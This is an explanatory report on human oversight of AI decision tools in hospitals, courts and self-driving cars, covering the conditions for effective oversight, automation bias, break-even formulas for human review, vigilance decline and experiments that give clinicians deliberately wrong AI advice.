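# Human oversight of AI in healthcare, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles: when it works and when it cannot

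## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of AI means a person monitors an AI system in use and intervenes to reduce harm from its errors. Hospitals, courts, police forces and car makers often cite this oversight as a reason their use of AI is safe. The person's tasks differ a good deal between settings.

In a hospital, software analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of bleeding inside the skull. A radiologist looks at the marked scan and decides what the report will say. In a courtroom, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has a risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judge may follow the score's recommendation or override it. On the road, a driver sits behind the wheel of a car that steers and brakes by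 itself, or a remote assistant in a control room is responsible for a whole fleet of driverless cars. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes such a fleet, in which the vehicles refer critical situations to the remote assistant while the software on board handles anything that cannot wait.

How much oversight a car needs from the person inside depends on its degree of automation, which the engineering association SAE International grades from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must oversee it by watching the road throughout the trip. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over at short notice when the system issues a request. At Level 4, the car drives itself within a set area or set of conditions and can reach a safe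 stop without anyone taking over. Its passengers don't have to oversee it, and any remaining oversight is done by people outside the car.

Radiologists, judges, drivers and remote assistants all oversee AI systems, and researchers have recently tried to define what their jobs have in common. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate work to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

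A nurse who happens to notice an odd reading has done good work, but this is not "deliberate" oversight, because nobody gave her the task or trained her for it. The effectiveness requirement is harder to meet because it depends only on results. A hospital that has a radiologist sign every AI-assisted report would still fail it if this prevented no harm.

### In the loop, on the loop, and after the fact

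An overseer in the loop, such as the judge or the radiologist, approves each decision before it takes effect. An overseer on the loop, such as the driver of a Level 2 car, watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when needed. If the driver does nothing, the car keeps going, whereas a case before the judge or radiologist waits until they act.

The legal scholar Johann Laux observed in a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that when AI systems carry out their own recommendations, people tend to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". A person on the loop has to notice a problem unprompted, often within seconds.

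A third kind of work happens later and deals with many cases at once. In the head-scan example, which comes from Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits past diagnoses and a clinical safety officer tracks whether the tool's performance drifts. If a pattern emerges, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, or the developer can retrain it. This comes too late to help a patient whose bleed everyone missed, but it can reveal faults that no single case would show, such as a tool that does worse for one group of patients than for another. A hospital may well want all three kinds of work at once, and one radiologist may use the tool, override it on a particular scan, and report a run of false alarms to the safety officer.

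### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for a person in one of these positions to reduce risk, which the Dagstuhl seminar adopted. The overseer needs access to the relevant knowledge, power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example of failed oversight for each condition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Some of the examples come from welfare offices, but the failures would look much the same in a clinic or a court.

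Knowledge comes first because the other conditions are of little use without it. For example, the authority to reject a score doesn't help an overseer who cannot tell whether the score is wrong. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. In the Basque Country, police officers and later judges used a tool called EPV-R, which estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. According to the EDPS, they often lacked the training to interpret its output and sometimes followed it without evaluating it critically.

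Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argues that no overseer can meet this condition, because organisations automate a task when the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. That seems too strong as a general claim. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to spot the risk and know a remedy, and a doctor may know something about the patient that the software was never given. But the objection does apply wherever the overseer has the same information as the machine and less skill in using it.

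A person's power to change the outcome can exist only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. EDPS also reports that advisers had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A button that works for only a fraction of a second gives the person little more influence.

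Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to EDPS, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators also criticised Uber for a design that did too little to detect or prevent such distraction. Putting on a show is arguably a failure of intention instead. Sterz and colleagues give a clearer example of failed self-control, a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. That person has not chosen to neglect the job, and a reminder to pay attention will not fix the problem.

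Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, shows that overseers can have the wrong intentions without malice. The system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices, which staff were supposed to validate. EDPS reports that many staff processed the notices without proper review, under internal policies and targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. On this account, the staff had the power and understanding to stop wrongful notices, but their employer had given them a different goal.

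As a rule of thumb, missing expertise undermines the first condition, while shortages of time, staff or authority undermine the other three. Too few staff means long shifts, wandering attention and pressure to clear the queue. The division isn't clean, because a rushed expert loses knowledge too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists who knew the subject well had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

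Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much knowledge or power an overseer needs, because the answer differs between, for example, a factory robot and a university admissions tool. The checklist that EDPS (2026) issued in May bases the level of oversight on risk: processing that could seriously affect people's rights needs formal and fail-safe oversight, while lighter arrangements may be enough for the rest.

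### Too much trust and too little

Even an overseer with time and training can show automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output with too little regard for evidence against it. Psychologists divide it into two forms. In an error of commission, the overseer follows wrong advice. For example, a radiologist reports a bleed because the software marked a harmless calcium deposit as one. In an error of omission, the overseer fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a radiologist misses a bleed that the software did not mark, but that she would have found if she had read the scan without the software.

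Omission errors are harder to trace afterwards because the records show the person and the machine in agreement. They are also a particular danger when the person is on the loop. A remote assistant who waits for vehicles to refer problems depends on the software to detect them, but the EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities, so a vehicle may never refer the problem.

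A risk score can also influence a judge more subtly. Sterz and colleagues describe the score as an anchor, meaning that a judge who has seen a high score pays more attention to the facts in the file that fit it and less to those that don't. The judge may still sincerely believe that the decision was independent.

Frequent agreement with a machine does not by itself prove automation bias, because a careful person will usually follow a tool that is usually right. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, while officers kept the final decision. EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation. But a high overall rate of agreement is weak evidence of what officers did when the tool was wrong, and those are the cases that would reveal automation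 bias.

The opposite fault is under-reliance, the rejection of good advice. Some people trust the system too little, or themselves too much, and replace accurate outputs with worse decisions of their own. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may also override the system to feel needed. Any remedy for automation bias risks increasing under-reliance. A general warning to distrust the software, for example, could lead radiologists to reject correct readings, because it doesn't help them identify the wrong ones.

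### What oversight is for

This report has so far treated oversight as a way to prevent harm from errors, as most of the research does. Legislators and institutions often want it to serve other purposes too. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a regulator might want the person to fill, including slowing the process and preserving somebody's job. Three aims matter most in medicine, criminal justice and driving.

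One purpose of oversight is to reduce errors. A person may correct a score that is factually wrong, or one that is reasonable in general but wrong for a particular defendant. They may also correct a score that is statistically accurate but reflects an unfair pattern, as when a risk estimate rises because of the neighbourhood someone lives in. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. The first is for the person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is to detect faulty outputs while the system appears to be working normally. The third is for the person and system together to do better than either would alone, which requires the person to leave correct outputs untouched.

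Another aim is to respect the person the decision affects. A defendant can speak to a judge, and the judge can listen and give reasons. Many people would value this even if it changed no outcomes. The third aim is to have someone who answers for the decision.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a court made fewer mistakes by following its risk scores mechanically than by letting judges depart from them. Removing the judges' discretion would then improve accuracy, but defendants would lose a hearing before someone able to decide otherwise. Crootof and colleagues point out that a regulator may reasonably want a person involved regardless of the effect on performance. That choice is defensible, but a regulator who makes it should not present the person as a safety measure.

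A person can also be held accountable for an error they were poorly placed to prevent. In August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was in such small type that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame, and so protects the technology, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that gives way in a crash.

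The four conditions help explain what is wrong with this. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome when they have knowledge, power and self-control, and that a responsible person also needs fitting intentions to be an effective overseer. An overseer without knowledge or power is therefore both a poor safeguard and an unfair target for blame. People in that position seem to sense this. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice.

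The public cannot see any of this. Laux noted in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that studies find people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. A patient may accept an AI-assisted diagnosis because a doctor checked it, with no way of knowing whether the doctor had time to disagree.

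## When does human review improve on the AI's own decision?

A doctor who has the time and authority to overrule an AI system will sometimes do so when the system is right. Human review therefore makes decisions more accurate overall only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

### The break-even point

Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let h be the overseer's catch rate, the share of those that the overseer corrects. Let f be the false override rate, the share of right recommendations that the overseer replaces with a wrong decision.

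The final decision is right if the AI was right and the overseer left it alone, which happens in (1 − e)(1 − f) of cases. It is also right if the AI was wrong and the overseer fixed it, which happens in e·h of cases. So:

Final accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·h

Without the overseer, accuracy would be 1 − e. Review therefore changes accuracy by e·h − (1 − e)·f, the errors caught minus the right answers spoiled. This is positive only if:

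h / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, this number is 9, so the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, the overseer must be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

Suppose an AI with a 10% error rate handles 1,000 cases, and the overseer corrects 40 of its 100 errors. If she also overrides 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, she adds 45 errors, and accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If she overrides only 2% of them, she adds 18 errors, and accuracy rises to 92.2%. A hospital would need a large audit to tell these two overseers apart, because their results differ in only 27 of 1,000 cases.

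If the developer improves the AI until it errs in 1% of cases, the better of the two overseers, still with a catch rate (h) of 40% and a false override rate (f) of 2%, corrects 4 errors in every 1,000 cases but introduces about 20. Accuracy falls from 99% to 97.4%. She improves on the AI only while its error rate is above f/(h + f), or about 4.8%. An upgrade can therefore make a previously helpful overseer harmful unless she becomes much more reluctant to override the AI.

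An overseer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones overrides both at the same rate, so review helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. Being good at the job isn't enough either. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives a hypothetical example of a tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If the doctors always substituted their own diagnosis, and their mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, they would correct 80% of its errors and spoil 20% of its right answers. The ratio of those two rates is 4, but it would have to exceed 9 to improve accuracy, because the tool is right nine times as often as it is wrong. Accuracy would instead drop to 80%. These doctors can still help, but only by overriding selectively, for instance when they have information about the patient that the tool lacks.

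An overseer who tries to catch more errors by being more suspicious also spoils more right answers. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements, distinguishes her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, from her criterion, which is how much evidence of an error she wants before she overrides. Suppose an overseer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 2% of right answers relaxes her criterion until she catches 60% of errors. In the standard version of the theory, if her sensitivity is unchanged, she now spoils about 6% of right answers. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, she fixes 60 and spoils 55 out of every 1,000, and accuracy drops from 92.2% to 90.5%.

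### When one mistake is worse than another

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and few hospitals or courts would. Let B be the harm avoided by catching an error and K the harm done by a false override. Review then does more good than harm if:

h / f > (1 − e) / e × K / B

Suppose the overseer who lowered accuracy to 89.5% reads head scans. For simplicity, suppose also that all the software's errors are missed bleeds and all her false overrides send healthy patients for a second scan. If a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as a needless scan, catching 40 bleeds does as much good as avoiding 800 needless scans, and she causes only 45. Her review is therefore worthwhile even though it makes the decisions less accurate. It would still be worthwhile if a missed bleed were only 1.2 times as bad as a needless scan.

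Weighting errors by their harm can also count against review. Suppose a judge's mistaken overrides mostly jail defendants who would have returned to court, while his correct ones mostly prevent missed hearings. Someone who thinks needless jail is much worse than a missed hearing could reject his review even if it raised accuracy. People disagree about these weights, and the formula doesn't determine what they should be.

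Review also takes time. At three minutes a case, 1,000 cases take 50 hours. The overseer who raises accuracy to 92.2% adds 22 correct decisions, which works out to more than two hours of review for each. Whether that is a good use of a radiologist's time depends on what else she could do with it.

### What experiments have found

Studies often report only the final accuracy, not h or f, but many compare a person who has AI help with the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

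Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as they usually do in a diagnosis or a bail decision. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, there was a small gain that could have been due to chance.

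People and AI together outperformed either alone when the person was better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results apply directly to human oversight.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. The break-even ratio was about 2.7 in both tasks, so the results differed because people were better at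 choosing when to override the AI on the birds. There, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures, a catch rate of 63% or more. With the reviews, they rejected more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI, though they can't confirm this from their data.

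If they are right, this supports Bainbridge's objection that organisations ask people to check machines that outperform them. But results vary widely around the averages, and most of that variation is unexplained. The tasks and processes that researchers chose to study may also not resemble real workplaces. For example, an experiment that gives participants only the information the AI has removes one of a doctor's main advantages, which is being able to talk to the patient. Where some errors matter much more than others, a negative g doesn't show that review is a mistake.

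Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at newer experiments with generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes are for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update supports the earlier result, but it comes from the same team, so it is not an independent replication.

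### Attention fades

One reason for a low catch rate is that people are bad at watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying this problem in the laboratory in the 1940s, with a test meant to mimic the work of wartime radar operators. Participants watched a clock hand move in regular steps and pressed a button when it made a double jump. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, the hand did this about 12 times per half-hour, and a session usually lasted two hours.

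Mackworth found that participants missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and Klein and Feltmate (2025) review some 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Later work suggests that the decline begins well before the half-hour. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

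Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a watch. Some think people become less able to tell signals from background. Others think people come to want more evidence before they respond. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while.

A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies supported a real loss of sensitivity in many kinds of task. Critics later pointed out that people in easy tasks raise almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then grow more reluctant to respond, their misses rise but their false alarms can't fall much further, so the statistics wrongly show a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think rejecting loss of sensitivity altogether goes too far.

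The dispute matters for oversight because an overseer who is reluctant to override the AI misses more of its errors but also overrides fewer of its correct decisions. An overseer who has lost sensitivity doesn't have that benefit, because she misses more errors at any given rate of false overrides.

These experiments apply most directly to overseers on the loop, such as the driver of a Level 2 car. They apply less directly to a radiologist, because the scan stays on the screen until she has finished with it, although she can still miss things for another reason.

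### Rare errors are easier to miss

In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched artificial images of baggage for a target. When half the images contained one, participants missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Participants had looked at images that stayed in view and answered that no target was there, so they had not missed a brief signal while their attention was elsewhere.

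*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that other researchers have found this effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in people watching for road hazards. The low rates used in the laboratory are realistic, since breast screening in North America finds an estimated three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

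*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People shifted strongly towards answering that no target was present (g = −1.80), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Eye-tracking studies suggest that part of the problem is a shorter search, because people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*).

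The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and they could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every image whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. People who oversee AI at work seldom get feedback that quickly, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem in practice.

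If overseers miss rare AI errors more often, as people searching baggage miss rare weapons more often, then cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% will lower the share of the remaining errors that an overseer catches. This is an inference, since most of the experiments had people search images without an AI's answer to check. If it holds, the result in the earlier example would be worse, because that example assumed the overseer would still catch 40% of errors after the upgrade.

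Her reluctance would be rational if all mistakes were equally bad. In that case, she should override the AI that errs 10% of the time only when the evidence in front of her is more than nine times as likely to accompany a wrong recommendation as a right one. For the AI that errs 1% of the time, that threshold rises to 99 times. Requiring such strong evidence becomes dangerous when missing an error is far worse than overriding a correct recommendation, and such cases are often the reason for having an overseer.

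### The same cases can fool both

The catch rate also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. In the earlier example, the doctors are right 80% of the time and the tool is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the doctors would be right in 80% of the cases the tool gets wrong. But a bleed that is faint on the scan may be hard for both to detect. If the doctors are right in only 30% of the cases the tool gets wrong, their catch rate can't exceed 30% unless the tool's answer prompts them to think again. A test of the doctors alone would not reveal this, because their overall accuracy could still be 80%.

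Shared errors can also create false confidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who combines private information with an AI's recommendation. In their model, the recommendation's benefit depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. They describe a mistake they call correlation neglect, in which people treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence. A judge may read a long criminal record, form a low opinion of the defendant, and then take a high risk score as confirmation, even though a score based largely on the same record adds little.

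This gives an organisation a reason to prefer an overseer who has different information from the AI over one who is slightly more accurate. A doctor who has examined the patient may catch an error that both the software and a better reader of scans would make.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* also connects these weaknesses to the way designers divide work between people and machines. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching, as Mackworth had already found. They are also poorly prepared to take over, because skills fade without practice and an operator who hasn't been running the process may not know what state it is in.

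The machine is also most likely to fail in unusual situations, so the operator needs more skill than in normal work just when she has had the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a simple model of how people lose skill through lack of practice, based on work by Singh and colleagues. In the model, people gain skill by dealing with the AI's failures and lose it steadily over time. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share γ / (φπ + γ) of the cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which people learn from failures and γ is the rate at which skill fades. If, for illustration, φ is ten times γ, people must work on half the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it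 fails 1% of the time.

The basic model assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct output, which seems too pessimistic. But the effect has the same direction as long as people learn less from checking a correct output than from diagnosing a failure.

Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, where operators could go for long periods without controlling anything by hand. Her argument applies less to radiologists who read every scan before looking at the software's answer, because they keep practising the skill they need. It applies more as the software takes over whole cases.

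Overseers may also never find out how their judgement compares with the machine's. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors fail to learn whether the machine is better, partly because they see the outcomes of only some of their choices. For example, a judge who detains a defendant against the machine's recommendation will never see whether that defendant would have come back to court, so he can't tell whether overriding it was a mistake.

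### Why vigilance gets more expensive

The difficulties above would affect even an overseer who was doing her best. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, studied how much an employer would have to pay her to keep checking carefully. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, explains that this amount rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

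Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result, which they treat as a special case. In their model, the employer cannot see how much effort a worker puts into checking and bases her pay on whether the final answers are right. Checking takes effort, and each further improvement in her catch rate takes more than the last. She knows how often the AI errs, cares only about pay and effort, and can always submit the AI's answer unchecked. Her pay for a task can't fall below zero, so the employer cannot fine her for mistakes. She never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so f is zero and review cannot reduce accuracy.

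Suppose the employer pays a bonus R for every right answer. The worker's checking affects the bonus only if the AI is wrong, which happens with probability e, so raising the share of errors she catches by a small amount Δh earns her an extra e·R·Δh on average. She stops improving when the extra effort outweighs that gain. If e falls to a tenth, R must rise tenfold for her to keep catching the same share of errors.

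For illustration, Yin and colleagues use a simple cost of effort, h²/2, which leads the worker to choose a catch rate of e·R. To get a catch rate of 40%, the employer must offer a bonus of 4 units per right answer when the AI errs in 10% of cases, and 40 units when it errs in 1%. The worker's cost of effort is 0.08 units a case both times. The bonus is so much larger because the employer pays it on nearly every case, including all those the AI got right without her.

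Spot checks do not solve this problem if the employer pays only for right answers on the cases it samples. Yin and colleagues show that if pay is proportional to the number of right answers, expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/e, where e is the AI's error rate. More elaborate payment rules might require less, but the required pay still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The proof covers only pay based on the accuracy of ordinary work. An employer can avoid this increase by planting errors and rewarding workers for finding them, because the number of planted errors does not depend on how good the AI is.

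According to Wharton, an employer who won't pay for vigilance may delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A tool that fails in predictable places is also easier to oversee than one that fails equally often but unpredictably, because the overseer knows where to look.

The model assumes that workers care only about pay and effort, so it fits a contractor paid per image labeled better than a judge or a salaried doctor. Professionals may also check carefully out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention. The model cannot establish this because it leaves those norms out.

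Some experimental evidence suggests that people make less effort when the AI is good. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes a study in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality to help them assess résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with the weaker one, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and became better at working with it. Financial incentives can change this behaviour. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement should add most improved joint performance, but also increased mental load and reduced the number of tasks participants completed.

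In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight. The paper attributes this low weight mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. A reviewer who behaves this way may miss the AI's confident mistakes and still override too many of its correct answers.

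## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

It is hard to measure how often doctors catch an AI's mistakes in ordinary practice, because nobody knows at the time which of its answers are wrong. Researchers estimate the rate directly by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice, usually mixed with correct advice, and counting how often the clinicians reach the right answer anyway.

### Wrong suggestions about images

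In the best-known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first 10 suggested grades were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

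When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the right grade 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3%, and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. A hospital that looked only at scans where the AI was right would have seen little reason to prefer a senior reader.

The system's suggestions were wrong on 30% of the 40 scans, so a radiologist who simply copied them would have been right on 70%. The reported rates imply that the inexperienced group got about 62% right and the very experienced group about 71%. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions, by about one percentage point. If the system had been wrong on 10% of scans instead, and the radiologists' accuracy on correct and incorrect suggestions had stayed the same, even the very experienced group would have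 done worse than the system alone.

The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% is between scans with a right suggestion and scans with a wrong one, so it reflects both the help that radiologists got from right suggestions and the harm done by wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, treats the evidence of harm from relying on AI as preliminary for reasons like this. Five radiology societies still cite the result in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* among their reasons to question whether a reader and an AI will catch each other's errors.

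Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, first tested people without AI. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden and asked whether each ear was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind the drum. The participants then reviewed the same photographs with probabilities from an invented AI, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs.

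Participants' accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs where the AI was right, and fell from 41% to 25% on the three where it was wrong. Overall it rose from 64% to 75%, so most patients would have been better off with the AI. The invented system would have scored 86% by itself. But when participants who had been right alone then saw a wrong suggestion, they gave up the right answer 54% of the time (174 of 322 occasions).

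Three photographs are not many, however, and they were harder than the others to begin with.

### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

A written case gives a doctor more to reason about than a photograph does, and more opportunity to check the AI's answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference material.

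Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

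Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, it was 18.3 points. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the 14-point difference overall implies an average difference of about 28 points on the flawed cases.

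Doctors in the trial were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. Every physician had taken the course, so the result can't show whether it helped. The same research group has since tried behavioural nudges in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

One could object that the 14-point loss shows the effect of wrong information in general, not of trust in a machine. A doctor who receives a referral letter with the wrong diagnosis will also tend to do worse, and that isn't automation bias.

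The trial cannot settle this, because both groups knew that their recommendations came from ChatGPT. It would need a control group that got the same flawed recommendations on the same cases but believed a human colleague had written them. If that group's performance fell as much as the ChatGPT group's, the objection would be right. If it fell less, the difference would be due to trust in a machine. A group with no recommendations would instead show whether flawed advice left the doctors worse off than no advice.

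*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* discusses an earlier experiment that was close to the first of these designs. Physicians read chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy under both labels. This supports the objection, although a short note on an X-ray may persuade people differently from a chatbot's fluent argument.

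In either case, the overseer has failed to catch the error and the patient is harmed. The dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Teaching doctors how AI systems fail might help if they trust machines in particular too much. If any plausible wrong suggestion can mislead them, such teaching will probably help less, and reducing the number of wrong suggestions that reach them becomes more important.

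### Learning from what happens to patients

Even a doctor who follows bad advice at first might become suspicious when patients don't respond as the AI predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as not very sensitive. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient recovered.

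The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones, when the correct answer for both groups was 50.

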